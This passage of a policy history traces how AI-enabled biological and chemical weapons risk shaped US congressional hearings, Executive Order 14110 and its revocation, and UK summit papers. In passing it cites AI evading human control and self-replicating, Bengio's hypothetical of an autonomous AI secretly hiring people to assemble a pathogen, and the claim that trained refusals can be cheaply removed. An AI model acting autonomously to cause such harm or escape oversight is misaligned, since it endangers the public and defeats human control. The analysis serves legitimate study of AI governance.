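Cyber risk was as strong a candidate politically as biological risk and was easier to test, so biology probably became the leading example because its possible harm was greater. Estimates put the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack at $10 billion and the damage from COVID-19 in the trillions. In December 2024, before events pushed cyber risk up the agenda, Karnofsky wrote that the case for very high damage was weaker for cyberattacks than for some other risks, partly because an AI model that finds software flaws can also help defenders repair them.

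Scale also made chemical weapons a secondary concern. A poison does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants more victims generally needs more of it. Karnofsky's list grouped "chemical or biological" weapons, but he supported it by citing the costs of pandemics. Chemical weapons entered policy largely through this pairing or under the wider heading of CBRN, with fewer arguments made about them specifically.

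Nuclear weapons could kill on a vast scale, but information is a smaller part of the problem because building one also takes uranium or plutonium, which governments already guarded closely. CSIS accepts that AI may assist with specific aspects of a weapons programme. Two of the six dangerous capabilities on Karnofsky's list concerned chemical and biological weapons, and none concerned nuclear ones. He did borrow a test from nuclear history, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb without access to classified information.

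### The charges of distraction and capture

Critics in 2023 objected less to the focus on biology than to the focus on catastrophic risks in general. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once, and asked what to do "if you only have one shot."

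RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Government documents can cover both, as Biden's order did by also addressing civil rights, privacy and workers. Hearings allow less time, and Amodei spent his spoken remarks on biology, although his written testimony included bias, privacy and misinformation. This supports the critics' point about attention, but it does not show that any particular law on present harms failed as a result.

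Critics charged that rules justified by the risk of catastrophe would protect the largest companies, a form of regulatory capture. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted firms to obtain a licence before working on advanced AI, and Raji argued that only a few could afford to comply. Alstott said he had also shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals that built less dangerous systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

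Both predictions depend on which developers a law covers. A licence for every developer would favour companies with large legal departments, whereas duties only for the most expensive models would spare small companies. Bordelon told Schreckinger that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the risks, but a rule proposed in good faith can still entrench the companies able to meet it.

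Critics also complained about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the company, and the fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI. However, Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to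 his charity.

By 2024 conservatives had taken up the charge of regulatory capture. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the executive order and that the order protected established AI companies. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress, which suggests that RAND influenced the drafting but does not prove it. The letter is partisan. Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the AI companies' charitable arm, and he treated safety testing as an extension of what he called the administration's censorship of social media. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order and list the staff who had worked on it.

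## Congress in 2023 and 2024: testimony and proposed laws

Members of both parties drafted bills on AI and weapons of mass destruction in 2023 and 2024, but none became law. Cruz therefore attacked an executive order, since there was no statute to attack. RAND's Jason Matheny had mentioned the danger to senators as early as March 2023, but the hearing that drew wide attention to it was held on 25 July by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. It was the full committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

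Amodei testified alongside the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five senators as present: the Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Jon Ossoff, and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

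### Amodei's forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as existing problems, and AI systems escaping human control as a more distant risk. He asked the senators to focus on the period in between, two to three years away, when AI systems might be good enough at science to help people cause large-scale destruction.

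Anthropic's six-month study had examined whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge whose absence, in his view, kept most people from making a biological weapon. He reported that they could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said that if models kept improving at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years they could fill in all the missing steps, which would enable many more people to attempt a large-scale attack.

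To justify the extrapolation, Amodei estimated a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Together these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the period of his forecast. The estimate covers only what goes into a model. Amodei gave the senators no figures for how quickly models were closing the gaps in biological knowledge, though he offered private briefings on the study.

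The forecast also became stronger as people repeated it. Amodei had written that it applied only if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left that condition out of his opening remarks, and later in the hearing he described the biological risks as "likely to come in two to three years", according to Hendrix's transcript. Blumenthal, who had read the testimony beforehand, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. When Hawley asked what Congress should do, Amodei told him to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned that "we're going to have a really bad time" if there were no restraints by then.

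The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. He had predicted a capability, not an attack, so the absence of a catastrophe does not refute him. His written condition also makes the forecast harder to check, because the leading companies did add safeguards. In May 2025, within the forecast period, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it said it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That decision supports the direction of the forecast, but it was a precaution by Amodei's own company. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can fill in *all* the missing steps, and a full test would mean helping a novice make a biological weapon.

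Amodei recommended that Congress protect the supply of advanced chips, require safety tests before companies release new models, and fund research into better tests. He wanted national security risks tested first. The same system could later cover bias or a model's ability to escape control, and he thought it might be best to use the nearer dangers as practice for the distant ones. He also warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

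### The other witnesses and the senators

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described three ways AI might cause major harm: deliberate misuse, accidents and loss of control. His examples of misuse included chemical and biological weapons. He also imagined an autonomous AI system that ordered DNA online and hired people who did not realise they were helping to assemble a pathogen. Because he feared all three kinds of harm, his proposals went beyond testing chatbots to include licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, a register of large models, and restrictions on how biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms shared sensitive data.

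Russell wanted the government to make developers withdraw from the market any system that broke certain rules. He expected the prospect of losing a product to push them to learn how their systems worked. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) supported this proposal with the two best-known demonstrations, the drug-discovery experiment and the MIT classroom exercise. His shortened quotation from the drug-discovery paper implied that the software had rated all 40,000 molecules as more toxic than known chemical weapons, when it had given only some of them that rating. He did not mention that the MIT exercise had no comparison group.

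None of the senators present disputed the biological warning, but only Blumenthal pursued it at any length. He contrasted Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with another company's apparent use of graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but he cared more that officials could revise the tests as they learned. Blumenthal also tended to mix the risk of people misusing AI with the risk of AI acting autonomously. He imagined a superhuman AI that would develop a pandemic virus "on its own", a danger Amodei had said was further off.

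The other senators asked about different subjects. Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then about how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. In his answer, Amodei returned to his forecast, saying that new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven years and that he expected some dangerous uses of AI to arrive sooner.

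Press coverage gave the weapons more prominence than the senators had. Bloomberg put them in its headline, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued the next day, highlighted large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved overseas. Blumenthal closed the hearing by celebrating "bipartisan unanimity", but the senators had agreed only that Congress should act on AI, not on which danger a law should address.

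### From the hearing to the Senate roadmap

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law. It would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with a new independent body and get a licence, and would let people harmed by AI sue. The outline also covered national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children, but had no separate heading for biological weapons. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the outline "a strong and positive step" when he testified on 12 September, according to America's Newspapers' *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. The senators did not turn it into a comprehensive bill before that Congress ended.

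The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, started a separate series of nine closed "AI Insight Forums", which he held with Senators Rounds, Heinrich and Young between September and December 2023. The forum on 6 December covered "doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for that forum, drew partly on his July testimony. In his statement to the Senate that month, Casagrande admitted that his team lacked an adequate comparison with the internet, and he gave senators a more careful account of the evidence than they had heard in July.

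The four organisers published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for the Senate. They recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year, and listed assessing AI-enhanced CBRN threats among the work to be funded. They asked the relevant committees to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release, but proposed no requirement themselves. Roll Call wrote in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that the roadmap had "largely sidestepped" the threat AI posed to humans. The Republican senator Mitt Romney complained to Roll Call that the United States had still taken no regulatory action on the most serious consequences of AI.

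### The Romney framework and its bill

Romney had already sent Schumer's group an alternative framework on 16 April 2024, together with the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King. It covered the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. In their letter, published by Senator Jack Reed (2024), the four senators explained that they meant to add to proposals on other risks, not to replace them.

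The framework would have applied at three stages. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware would check their customers and report large purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model and build in safeguards against the four risks. Before release, they would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence, which would also determine how widely they could share it. The senators offered four options for who would oversee the process, including a new agency and a body to coordinate existing ones. They put the framework forward only for discussion, as MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action Targets Risks, Private Sector Help* reported at the time, although the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, titled *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, is labelled "enacted".

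Because the framework covered only four risks, the senators avoided the arguments over bias, copyright and political speech, but they also left out AI that acts harmfully without anyone directing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with that danger, welcomed the framework but objected to the omission. It argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that a system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well.

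In practice, the framework would also have missed the biological AI models of the time. It applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and biological models used far fewer.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, based on the framework. They added radiological weapons to the list and settled on a single overseer, an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* stressed defending frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries. The new emphasis on rivalry with other countries may have been meant for the incoming Republican majority, although the sponsors did not say so. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"*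 (2024) is dated 20 December, two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired.

### The narrower biosecurity bills

Other members introduced bills on biological risks without first settling how to regulate AI. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored most of the Senate bills. He announced the earliest a week before Amodei testified, so the hearing cannot have prompted it.

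| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would have required | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (July 2023) | Senators Markey (D) and Ted Budd (R); Representative Anna Eshoo (D) | The health department's preparedness office would assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens or biological or chemical weapons | Expired in January 2025 |
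| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (July 2023) | Senators Budd (R) and Markey (D) | The health department would write a strategy for health emergencies caused by the misuse of AI | Expired in January 2025 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (July 2023) | Senator Markey (D); Representative Eshoo (D) | The health department would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders and customers | Expired in January 2025 |
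| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (July 2024) | Representatives Rich McCormick (R) and Yadira Caraveo (D) | The federal standards agency, NIST, would support technical standards for DNA screening | Approved by the House science committee; expired in January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Senators Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (independent) and Hassan (D) | A new Commerce Department office would oversee frontier models for CBRN and cyber risks | Expired in January 2025 |

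The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have placed the heaviest duty on private companies, whether or not a customer had used AI. Markey and Budd's two joint bills would have required only an assessment and a strategy. Neither passed, so the cost of regulation cannot fully explain Congress's inaction.

### Why no general law followed

Responsibility for the subject was divided among several committees. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan came from Judiciary. The health committees handled DNA screening and pandemic preparedness, while the science and commerce committees dealt with NIST and the Commerce Department. Cruz, who sat on Senate Commerce, was hostile to federal safety testing. The roadmap left the writing of laws to the relevant committees, which kept these divisions in place.

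Congress also ran short of time. Schumer's forums took up the autumn of 2023, and the roadmap appeared less than six months before a general election. Members might have attached the health bills to the main law on pandemic preparedness, but Congress let parts of that law lapse when it came up for renewal in September 2023. Blumenthal's subcommittee was still taking testimony on 17 September 2024, when its witnesses included former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Hendrix.

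The companies were divided over regulation. Microsoft praised the Blumenthal–Hawley outline and Amodei asked for compulsory tests, but his co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, as did many investors and supporters of open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* reported doubts about the Romney framework within days of its release. Opposition to licences probably discouraged the broader proposals, but it explains little about why bills that would have required a study failed. Its effect is difficult to measure because none of these bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

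The White House had also reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. Four days before the July hearing, it obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, which Blumenthal complained at the hearing were "unspecific and unenforceable". Biden's order in October gave agencies much of the work that the assessment bill would have required. Romney and his colleagues listed the order's reporting rules in their letter and asked Congress to consider a permanent framework. Their bill expired on 3 January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January.

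## The 2023 US executive order: its chemical, biological and nuclear provisions

The Biden administration began with promises from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to test major new models, partly with outside experts, and to give significant attention to whether those models could lower the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The list of risks also included cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias, but not nuclear weapons. The accompanying fact sheet, however, singled out biosecurity and cybersecurity as leading sources of risk, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

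The promises applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of GPT-4, Claude 2 and their contemporaries. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. The companies had therefore not promised any new tests of the chatbots they already sold, which Esvelt and Casagrande had used to alarm officials. Specialised biological models were unlikely ever to qualify, since a program that designs proteins is not "overall" more powerful than GPT-4. The companies would publish their safety evaluations only as far as they could do so responsibly, and they faced no stated penalty for breaking the commitments. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

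### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was signed on 30 October 2023. It defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in unlabelled data), has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

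The order gives three examples of such tasks, involving CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The CBRN example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use the weapons. This would not cover a model that helped only specialists, for instance by letting them design more harmful weapons than those that already exist. However, the words "such as" before the list meant that the tasks could include other dangers.

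A model could meet the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In an annotated copy of the order from CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained this clause by noting that a user can often modify a finished model for a few hundred dollars and can easily train the refusals away.

### The reporting duty and its legal basis

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on non-state actors' access to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list omitted chemical, radiological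 and nuclear weapons.

The reporting provisions required companies to report test results but not to run tests, so a company that had never examined its model's knowledge of biological weapons had no results to submit. Unlike the licensing plans then before the Senate, the provisions did not let Commerce block a model's release.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The act allows the government to demand information from companies, including for studies of what industry can do. Commerce later explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said that arms manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber defences, so officials needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. The department added only at the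 end that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries or non-state actors who used AI to develop weapons.

That argument supports a survey of the AI industry fairly well. It supports measures to prevent bioterrorism less well, because a chatbot's advice to a terrorist is equally dangerous whether or not the armed forces want to buy the chatbot. But Congress had not passed a more suitable law. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified.

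### Two compute thresholds

Nobody can know before training whether a model will meet a definition based on dangerous abilities. The order therefore set provisional thresholds based on compute, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. One covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The other covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth as many. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than twelve days.

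A hypothetical model illustrates the effect of the lower threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of data units. Suppose a university group trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion units of genetic sequence:

6 × (10 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The model exceeds the biological threshold by a fifth but falls short of the general one by a factor of about 830. If the group had 100 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, training would take about five weeks. The same chips would need 79 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order could therefore apply to well-funded academic projects under the lower threshold, but only to the largest companies under the higher one.

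The example also shows a mismatch between the order's definition and its provisional thresholds. A model trained only on genomes has arguably not learned from "broad data", and one with 10 billion parameters is smaller than the definition requires, yet the thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them. The drafters evidently wanted to cover specialised biological models, but they used a definition written for general ones.

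Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because a model's abilities also depend on its data and its developers' skill. A large model of crop genomes could exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations and have little bearing on weapons, while a model below that threshold could go unreported whatever its training data contained. As methods improve, more capable models can also fall below a fixed threshold. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, as Amodei estimated, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would produce results that would have needed 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2023.

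The case for using compute as the reporting threshold is practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when the government still has time to ask questions, and can calculate it without handling dangerous information. Developers who crossed the threshold faced reporting requirements, not a ban, so the burden was relatively small if a harmless model was caught by mistake. The order also required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. These arguments are strong for general-purpose models, whose abilities had tended to grow with compute. They are weaker for biological models, whose abilities depend heavily on the choice of training data. A rule that covered pathogen data as well as compute would have targeted those models better.

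### Who had to do what

Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It called for studies of the danger and controls on synthetic DNA. The nuclear work fell mainly to the Energy Department under section 4.1. The department had to build tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities as well as current models. The department also had to develop safeguards. Biden required all this only as far as existing law and available funding allowed.

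The dates in the table follow from the number of days each provision allowed.

| Who, and the task | Deadline | Required output | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: make developers report on powerful models | 28 January 2024 | Continuing reports to the government | Survey in January 2024 and proposed rule that September; presidential mandate ended in January 2025 |
| Defense: commission the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 (for the contract) | Independent study | Published in March 2025, after the revocation |
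| Homeland Security: assess how AI could assist or counter CBRN threats | 27 April 2024 | Report to the president | Finished in April 2024, public in June; recommendations not binding |
| White House science office: write a DNA-screening framework | 27 April 2024 | Criteria and methods for DNA sellers | Issued on 29 April 2024; Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| Commerce, through NIST: begin work with industry on screening standards | 27 April 2024 | Specifications and guides for possible use by sellers | Depended on the framework, so the May 2025 order unsettled this work too |
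| Energy: develop tests and safeguards for AI models | 26 July 2024 | A plan, evaluation tools and testbeds | Instruction revoked, though the revocation did not erase finished tools |
| Chief Data Officer Council: write guidelines for checking federal data before release | 26 July 2024 | Guidelines, then reviews by each agency within 180 days | Instruction revoked in January 2025 |
| Research funders: make grant recipients buy DNA from sellers that follow the framework | 26 October 2024 | Conditions on federal funding | Reopened with the framework in May 2025; new national policy in November 2026 |
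| Homeland Security: devise stress tests for DNA screening | 26 October 2024 | A testing framework and annual reports | Duty to report each year ended with the order |

Two of these tasks worked indirectly. The science office had only to "encourage" DNA sellers to screen purchases, and the pressure to do so came from conditions on their customers' grants. The data task addressed the possibility that harmless-looking government datasets might become dangerous when combined or used to train an AI model. If the council met its deadline exactly, agencies had until 22 January 2025 to finish their reviews, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

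The order had other provisions related to the same dangers. It required NIST to start work on evaluating harmful AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models. The new US AI Safety Institute became central to the evaluation work.

### The Homeland Security report

The order asked Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating or overseeing AI models that might present CBRN risks. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office delivered its report to the White House in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). MeriTalk reported that the department released the 24-page document on 21 June.

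The office's main warning was that known gaps in American biological and chemical security regulation and enforcement, together with wider use of AI, "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes, both deliberate and accidental. That passage, quoted in Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), is unusual among official statements of the period because it includes accidents. The office still saw access to laboratories as an obstacle for attackers, but worried about cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers and might let someone develop weapons components unnoticed. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a broader warning that access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". These warnings were about what could happen and did not address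 how much AI had already increased anyone's ability to attack.

The office also said that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development, and that several agencies shared the work, which made it harder to exchange information. It added that companies took different approaches to safety and had uneven access to specialists in chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that the companies all meant well but were "not quite sure exactly how" to go about it.

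Her office's recommendations included:

- keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train;
- standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- customer checks for high-risk tools, and more oversight of remotely controlled laboratories;
- a common framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards;
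- more selective release of source code and model weights.

In GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan said that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors". Her office wanted to limit the dangers without losing the benefits for chemistry and biology, so it also proposed using AI for disease surveillance and diagnosis. It had no power to enforce its proposals. Defense One reports that a department spokesperson told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to carry out the recommendations through existing government groups and would include AI in its own planning. The order had asked for advice on regulation, and the office mostly proposed guidance, shared standards and consensus among agencies.

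### The proposed reporting rule

On 11 September 2024, Commerce tried to turn its one-off survey into a permanent reporting system. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions on training, security, test results and other risks. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau said the information was vital for checking that models had "limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors".

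The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also noted in the Federal Register that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". On these figures, the reporting system would have placed very little burden on the industry, although opponents described the order as a heavy burden on American AI. The government would also have learned little about most models then on the market.

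Commerce's proposal for a lasting rule left out biological models, and with them the order's most distinctive attempt to cover specialised biological AI. Commerce promised to deal with biological models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations in "a separate survey" but gave no date. The public had until 11 October to comment, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump took office in January.

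### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 rescinded executive actions and gave no separate reason for including it. Three days later, Trump issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called some existing AI policies barriers to innovation. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim of American "global AI dominance". Neither of Trump's orders mentioned CBRN weapons.

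An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to his departments. Revoking it cancels the instruction, but whether each thing a department has already produced remains in effect depends on its own legal basis. This made the effects of the revocation uneven and hard to determine, and *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) still described them as unsettled days later.

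The clearest loss from the order's revocation was the reporting duty. Commerce no longer had a presidential mandate to collect test results from developers, and the definition and both compute thresholds were revoked too. The department had proposed a rule to implement the order, but the order was no longer in force. The Defense Production Act still was, so a president could order similar surveys again but was not required to. Unfinished tasks under the order also lost their deadlines.

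Completed studies outlasted the order because no one had to enforce them. The Homeland Security report remained available, and the National Academies finished their study under an existing contract. The DNA framework also stayed in place because the science office had issued it separately, but only until Trump took up biological research policy in May.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, completed another task set by the order. It was a separate presidential document, so revoking the order did not cancel it. Trump had it reviewed separately, along with all of Biden's other security memoranda. The order had also used a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, to seek reports on foreigners who trained large models on American cloud services. In March 2025, the White House told Congress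 that this emergency continued because it rested on the 2015 order.

The companies' promises of July 2023 did not depend on the order. By their terms, they were to last until regulation replaced them. The revocation removed the nearest federal substitute, and testing frontier models was again largely voluntary under US policy.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The new order's provisions for overseeing advanced models, however, concern cybersecurity. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and giving the government access to them is still voluntary for developers.

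## The United Kingdom and the international AI summits

On 26 October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He was speaking at the Royal Society in London, four days before Biden signed his executive order and a week before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. None of these meetings produced a binding rule on AI and weapons. In Seoul, however, ministers described the kind of help with weapons that would make an AI model a severe risk, and companies promised to set their own limits. The Paris and New Delhi summits concentrated on other subjects.

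### Sunak's case and the papers behind it

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) put chemical and biological weapons first in his list of dangers, ahead of terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and the loss of human control over AI. He argued that governments had to be involved because only they could properly assess risks to national security. Companies were then the only ones testing their models, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain needed partners, including China, because AI crossed borders. He used the weapons risk to justify diplomacy and a new government testing institute but not a law, saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

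Sunak said that he didn't want to be alarmist and that nobody needed to lose sleep. He had just quoted a statement about human extinction, so he may not have been talking about weapons as well. He didn't estimate how likely an AI-assisted weapon was. He called the three papers the government published with the speech "a stark warning", but their claims about weapons were more guarded than that.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew partly on intelligence assessments. It named "weapon instruction" as one of six significant risks that could appear by 2025, and mentioned chemical, biological and radiological weapons but not nuclear weapons. Officials judged digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud more likely and more harmful over that period.

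They expressed their confidence on a fixed scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent. They were almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks, and that generative AI would help less skilled attackers in general. They gave no probability that it would help with these weapons in particular, writing only that AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" and "could accelerate" the decline of other barriers, such as the need for equipment and tacit knowledge.

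The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, described the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical security as "still limited". Experts disagreed about how large the risk would become, and it was unclear whether the systems offered anything beyond a web search, because studies did "not yet control for this". The paper predicted that capabilities would grow soon, especially if laboratories became more automated.

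The Government Office for Science produced the third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts. The paper set out five scenarios for 2030. In one, intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons with powerful open-source AI. The Office stressed that the scenarios were not predictions, and it deliberately left out any future that was largely benign.

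Sunak's use of "could" fairly reflected this evidence, but the order in which he listed the risks did not, because his own officials had ranked digital risks higher in the short term. The papers gave good reasons to investigate the weapons risk but much weaker reasons to think that chatbots had already increased it.

Some critics wanted more attention to domestic concerns. *Government* (Gill and Shepley, 2023), an article for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that ministers must also prepare the country for AI's effects. The Government Office for Science had similarly written that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

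### What the summits produced

| Text | Weapons named | Main promise | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | To build a shared understanding of frontier risks and national policies to address them | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
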